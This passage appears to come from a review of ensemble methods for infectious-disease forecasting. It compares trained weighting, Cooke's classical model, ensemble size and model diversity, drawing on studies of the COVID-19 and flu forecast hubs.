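Frutos and colleagues suggest that short training windows suit volatile seasons such as 2024–25, which had several peaks, because the weights adapt faster. The pattern isn't consistent, since in 2022–23 the two-week median was the best version for the states but the worst of the medians nationally. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the untrained median may remain the better choice until one trained version repeatedly performs best. Training also starts late every year because the set of models changes between seasons and the weights need several weeks of new scores.

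### Why weights worked for COVID-19 deaths and not for cases

The weight formula comes from the US COVID-19 hub, where Ray and colleagues tested it in two stages. From July 2020 to April 2021 they tried many combination rules. On 3 May 2021 they selected a few and then scored them, unchanged, on forecasts up to March 2022. The trained versions combined the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks.

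During development, training improved the forecasts of both cases and deaths. In the second stage it still helped for deaths, but for cases the weighted mean and weighted median had an average WIS about 2,000 and 2,400 worse, respectively, than the equally weighted median. If the study had stopped in April 2021, its results would have favored using weights for cases just before they failed. An earlier article from the International Institute of Forecasters, *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021), reported modest but consistent gains for deaths and unclear results for cases, which differed from the hub researchers' own initial report.

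Ray and colleagues trace the difference to how stable the models' skill was. Reported cases give early warning of deaths, so a good model of deaths can often anticipate a change in the trend. Models such as Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes did this consistently, and the trained forecast beat the equally weighted median nearly every week.

Cases have no comparable early signal, and the models with the best recent scores were often just extending the latest trend. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The trained forecast then gave it more weight, but the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

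Ray and colleagues also calculated, in hindsight, the best weights for each week. These were only weakly related from one week to the next, so even a perfect estimate of last week's best weights would have been a poor guide to this week's. This problem differs from the estimation error that usually explains the forecast combination puzzle, and a longer record doesn't remove it. Weights that depend on the phase of the epidemic might remove it, but learning them would require data from several waves.

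Capping the weights limited the harm for cases, where caps near 0.2 or 0.3 gave much better scores than no cap, mainly around the peaks. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or higher made little difference because a single model rarely received that much weight in the trained forecast. A cap of 0.1, which amounts to an equally weighted median of the ten selected models, did not help for either. Ray and colleagues tested the caps only after seeing the failures, so the measured improvement is probably optimistic. The hub switched to trained weights for deaths in November 2021 and added a cap of 0.3 in January 2022.

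More complex weighting schemes helped little. Separate weights for each horizon slightly improved forecasts one and two weeks ahead and slightly worsened those three and four weeks ahead. Weights that directly optimized the combined forecast's WIS performed about as well at their best, but their performance depended more on the length of the training window and the number of models.

In Europe, the same fixed rules did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so for many countries the "top ten" contained only a handful of usable forecasts. Sherratt and colleagues tried a simpler scheme on the European submissions, weighting models by the inverse of their relative WIS. The table shows scores relative to the baseline.

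| Target | Equal-weight mean | Weighted mean | Equal-weight median | Weighted median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases, 2 weeks ahead | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks ahead | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Weighting greatly improved the mean for deaths two weeks ahead, presumably by reducing the influence of a few extreme forecasts. The median already limited their influence, and weighting never improved it in these rows. Switching from a mean to a median therefore helped more than any choice of weights.

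### Cooke's classical model

Relative WIS measures calibration and sharpness together. Cooke's classical model, a method for weighting expert judgements, scores the two separately and gives calibration much more weight. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to 22 models' forecasts of weekly deaths four weeks ahead, in 49 states during 2021.

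The method takes five quantiles from each forecast (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%), which divide the possible outcomes into six intervals. A calibrated model should have 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of outcomes in them. If pₖ are these expected shares and sₖ are the observed shares over J weeks, the calibration score is

C = P(χ² > 2J Σ sₖ log(sₖ/pₖ))

where χ² has five degrees of freedom. C is thus the p-value of a test of whether the model is calibrated. An information score, I, measures how concentrated the forecasts are compared with a uniform distribution over the range of all the forecasts and the outcome. A model's weight in a linear pool is proportional to C × I, and models whose C is below a cutoff get no weight. The method chooses the cutoff that gives the pool itself the highest value of C × I.

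Because C is a p-value, it falls very fast as calibration worsens. For example, if a model's 90% intervals contain 24 of 30 weekly outcomes, with three misses on each side and six outcomes in each of the four inner intervals, its C is 0.71. If another model's intervals contain only 18 of the 30, with six misses on each side and 5, 4, 4 and 5 outcomes in the inner intervals, its C is 0.0015. With equal information scores, the second model's weight would be roughly 1/470 of the first's. Information scores typically differ by a factor of three or less, so narrow intervals can't make up for poor calibration.

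Colonna and colleagues compared this weighted pool with an equally weighted linear pool and with the hub's quantile-wise median. At the 5% level, a calibrated forecast should fail the test in two or three of the 49 states. The weighted pool failed in none of the states, the median in 12 and the equally weighted pool in almost three-quarters of them. The median still had the highest typical value of C × I, 0.32 compared with 0.21 for the weighted pool and 0.01 for the equally weighted pool, because its forecasts were more concentrated. The equally weighted pool probably failed because it was too wide, as the theory predicts for a pool of 22 models that disagree.

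The weighted pool's perfect record is less impressive than it looks. Its weights for each state appear to come from the same 2021 outcomes that Colonna and colleagues used to test it, and the method sets its cutoff to maximize a product that includes the calibration score. With only about 32 usable weeks per state, some of that success is bound to be overfitting. The test also treats successive weeks as independent, although successive four-week-ahead forecasts cover much of the same period. The weighted pool's central forecasts were also the least consistent of the three, with a geometric standard deviation of 2.02 for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, compared with 1.59 for the equally weighted pool. A fair test would fit the weights on one period and score them on the next, as Ray and colleagues did.

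### How many models are enough

Researchers can also use stored forecasts to vary the number of models in an ensemble. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used European hub forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the UK and France, on 52 dates from March 2021 to March 2022. For each country and target, they built the quantile-wise median of every possible set of two or more models, provided all the models in the set had forecasts for at least half of the dates. They compared each of these medians with the median of all available models.

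Larger sets of models scored better on average, and the biggest improvements usually came as sets grew from two to four models. After that, performance levelled off or improved slowly, although forecasts of deaths in Poland kept improving for longer. With few exceptions, sets of four or more models beat the baseline. Results varied less between large sets than between small ones, partly because large sets drawn from the same pool share most of their members.

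Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, had found much the same in the United States. They tested every combination of models from a pool of 15 to 23, depending on the target, for flu-like illness, flu admissions, and COVID-19 cases, admissions and deaths. Every combination of more than three models beat the baseline. Going from four to seven models improved the average forecast of flu admissions by only 2% but reduced the interquartile range of the scores by 56.5%, so the main benefit of the extra models was that the choice of models mattered less.

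Correlated errors explain why the gains run out so early. If n unbiased models are equally accurate, their errors have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the error of their simple average has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as models are added. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of case models in the US COVID-19 hub. The next table compares this level of correlation with independent errors, setting a single model's typical (root mean squared) error to 1.

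| Models in the average | Typical error, correlation 0.6 | Typical error, independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.77 | 0 |

Combining four models gives almost three-quarters of the possible reduction in error. Going from four to seven would reduce the error by about 3%, close to the 2% that Fox and colleagues observed for flu. The agreement is only a rough check, since the formula applies to the squared error of a mean, while Fox and colleagues scored the quantiles of a median.

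An average of 0.60 also hides near-duplicates. When Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into four groups with similar errors, the average correlation within a group was 0.91. Adding another member of the same group would then achieve almost nothing. (Their own illustration of the gain from independent errors divides the error by n instead of √n, so it greatly exaggerates what independence could achieve.)

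### Picking the models with the best record

Some small sets of models in both studies beat the combination of all models, so Becker and colleagues tested whether such sets could be picked in advance. They selected the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best WIS over the previous four weeks and combined them by mean or median, with equal or inverse-score weights. Averaged over the five countries, the results were mostly close to those of the full median. Selection helped in some countries and hurt in others, more often for deaths. It helped most clearly for cases in Poland, but no feature of the selected models explained why.

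Fox and colleagues are more positive about selection, but they used a different comparison, testing selected sets against random sets of the same size. Sets of the models with the best individual scores beat random sets only 63% of the time. When they instead scored the combined forecast from every possible set and chose the set with the best past score, it beat a random set 88% of the time. This method also beat choosing models by their individual scores at about 90% of set sizes, with an average gain of 6.1%.

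The set of four models with the best past performance, though, did only about as well as the hub's published forecast, and adding more models to the set often made its forecasts worse. Neither study therefore gives a hub that already has 20 models much reason to discard most of them. Choosing the set with the best joint record is sensible for an agency that can use only four, but it requires a long record of the same models. FluSight often lacks such a record because its entrants change every year.

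Joint scores probably work better because they account for how the models' errors combine. If the three models with the best individual scores always miss in the same direction, replacing one with a slightly worse model that misses in the other direction can improve the joint score.

### Whether diverse models help

Becker and colleagues found no clear relationship between two kinds of diversity in a set of models and the performance of its combined forecast. They compared sets containing a single type of model (mechanistic, semi-mechanistic or statistical) with mixed sets, and they measured the distance between the component forecasts. They note that the result conflicts with theory, in which disagreement among accurate models lowers the combined error because their errors offset one another.

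The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the theory holds the average accuracy of the components fixed. The squared error of a mean forecast equals the components' average squared error minus their disagreement, and the linear pool's CRPS follows the same identity. Suppose the outcome is 0. Forecasts of −1 and 1 have an average squared error of 1 and a disagreement of 1, so their mean has no error. Forecasts of 1 and 3 also have a disagreement of 1, but their average squared error is 5, so their mean has a squared error of 4. In real sets of models, a large distance between forecasts often means that one of them is bad. The extra disagreement and the extra error can then roughly cancel, and disagreement would appear to have no effect.

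The type of model is also a poor guide to its errors. A mechanistic model and a statistical one that both rely on last week's case counts can miss the same turning point. Becker and colleagues had few single-type sets to compare, and their pool had no near-identical or clearly poor models, so they could test only a narrow range of diversity. They also used the median, for which the identity doesn't hold.

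Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, measure how much the combined forecast's score worsens when one model is left out, which is more useful than measuring diversity. For example, if three models forecast −1, −0.5 and 1 and the outcome is 0, the mean forecast is −0.17. Leaving out the forecast of 1 would move the mean to −0.75, so that forecast improves the mean a great deal, even though it is tied for the least accurate. The mean would be exactly right without the forecast of −0.5, the most accurate of the three.

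In real forecasts too, the model with the worst score can be the most valuable member of an ensemble. Kim and colleagues averaged the quantiles of nine models' four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts. For the week ending 25 December 2021, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst weighted interval score (WIS) of the nine, 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. It was still the most valuable member because it was the only model that predicted too many deaths, while the other eight predicted too few.

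Over 109 weeks and all 50 states, models with better scores generally contributed more to the average. The rankings by score and by contribution differed in only a few places. Karlen-pypm contributed more than BPagano-RtDriven, which had a slightly better weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better), and USC-SI_kJalpha contributed more than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID despite a WIS of 51.7 against 45.8. Five of the ten models had a negative contribution when added to an average of the other nine. For four of them, this partly reflects a penalty for missing forecasts, but the fifth, the hub's baseline, had no missing forecasts.

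Kim and colleagues' results apply to quantile averaging, in which the full size of an outlier's error affects the combined forecast. The median, which most hubs publish, would have gained much less from DELPHI's high forecast that December. Removing the highest of nine forecasts moves the median only from the fifth-lowest forecast to halfway between the fourth and fifth, however high the removed forecast was.
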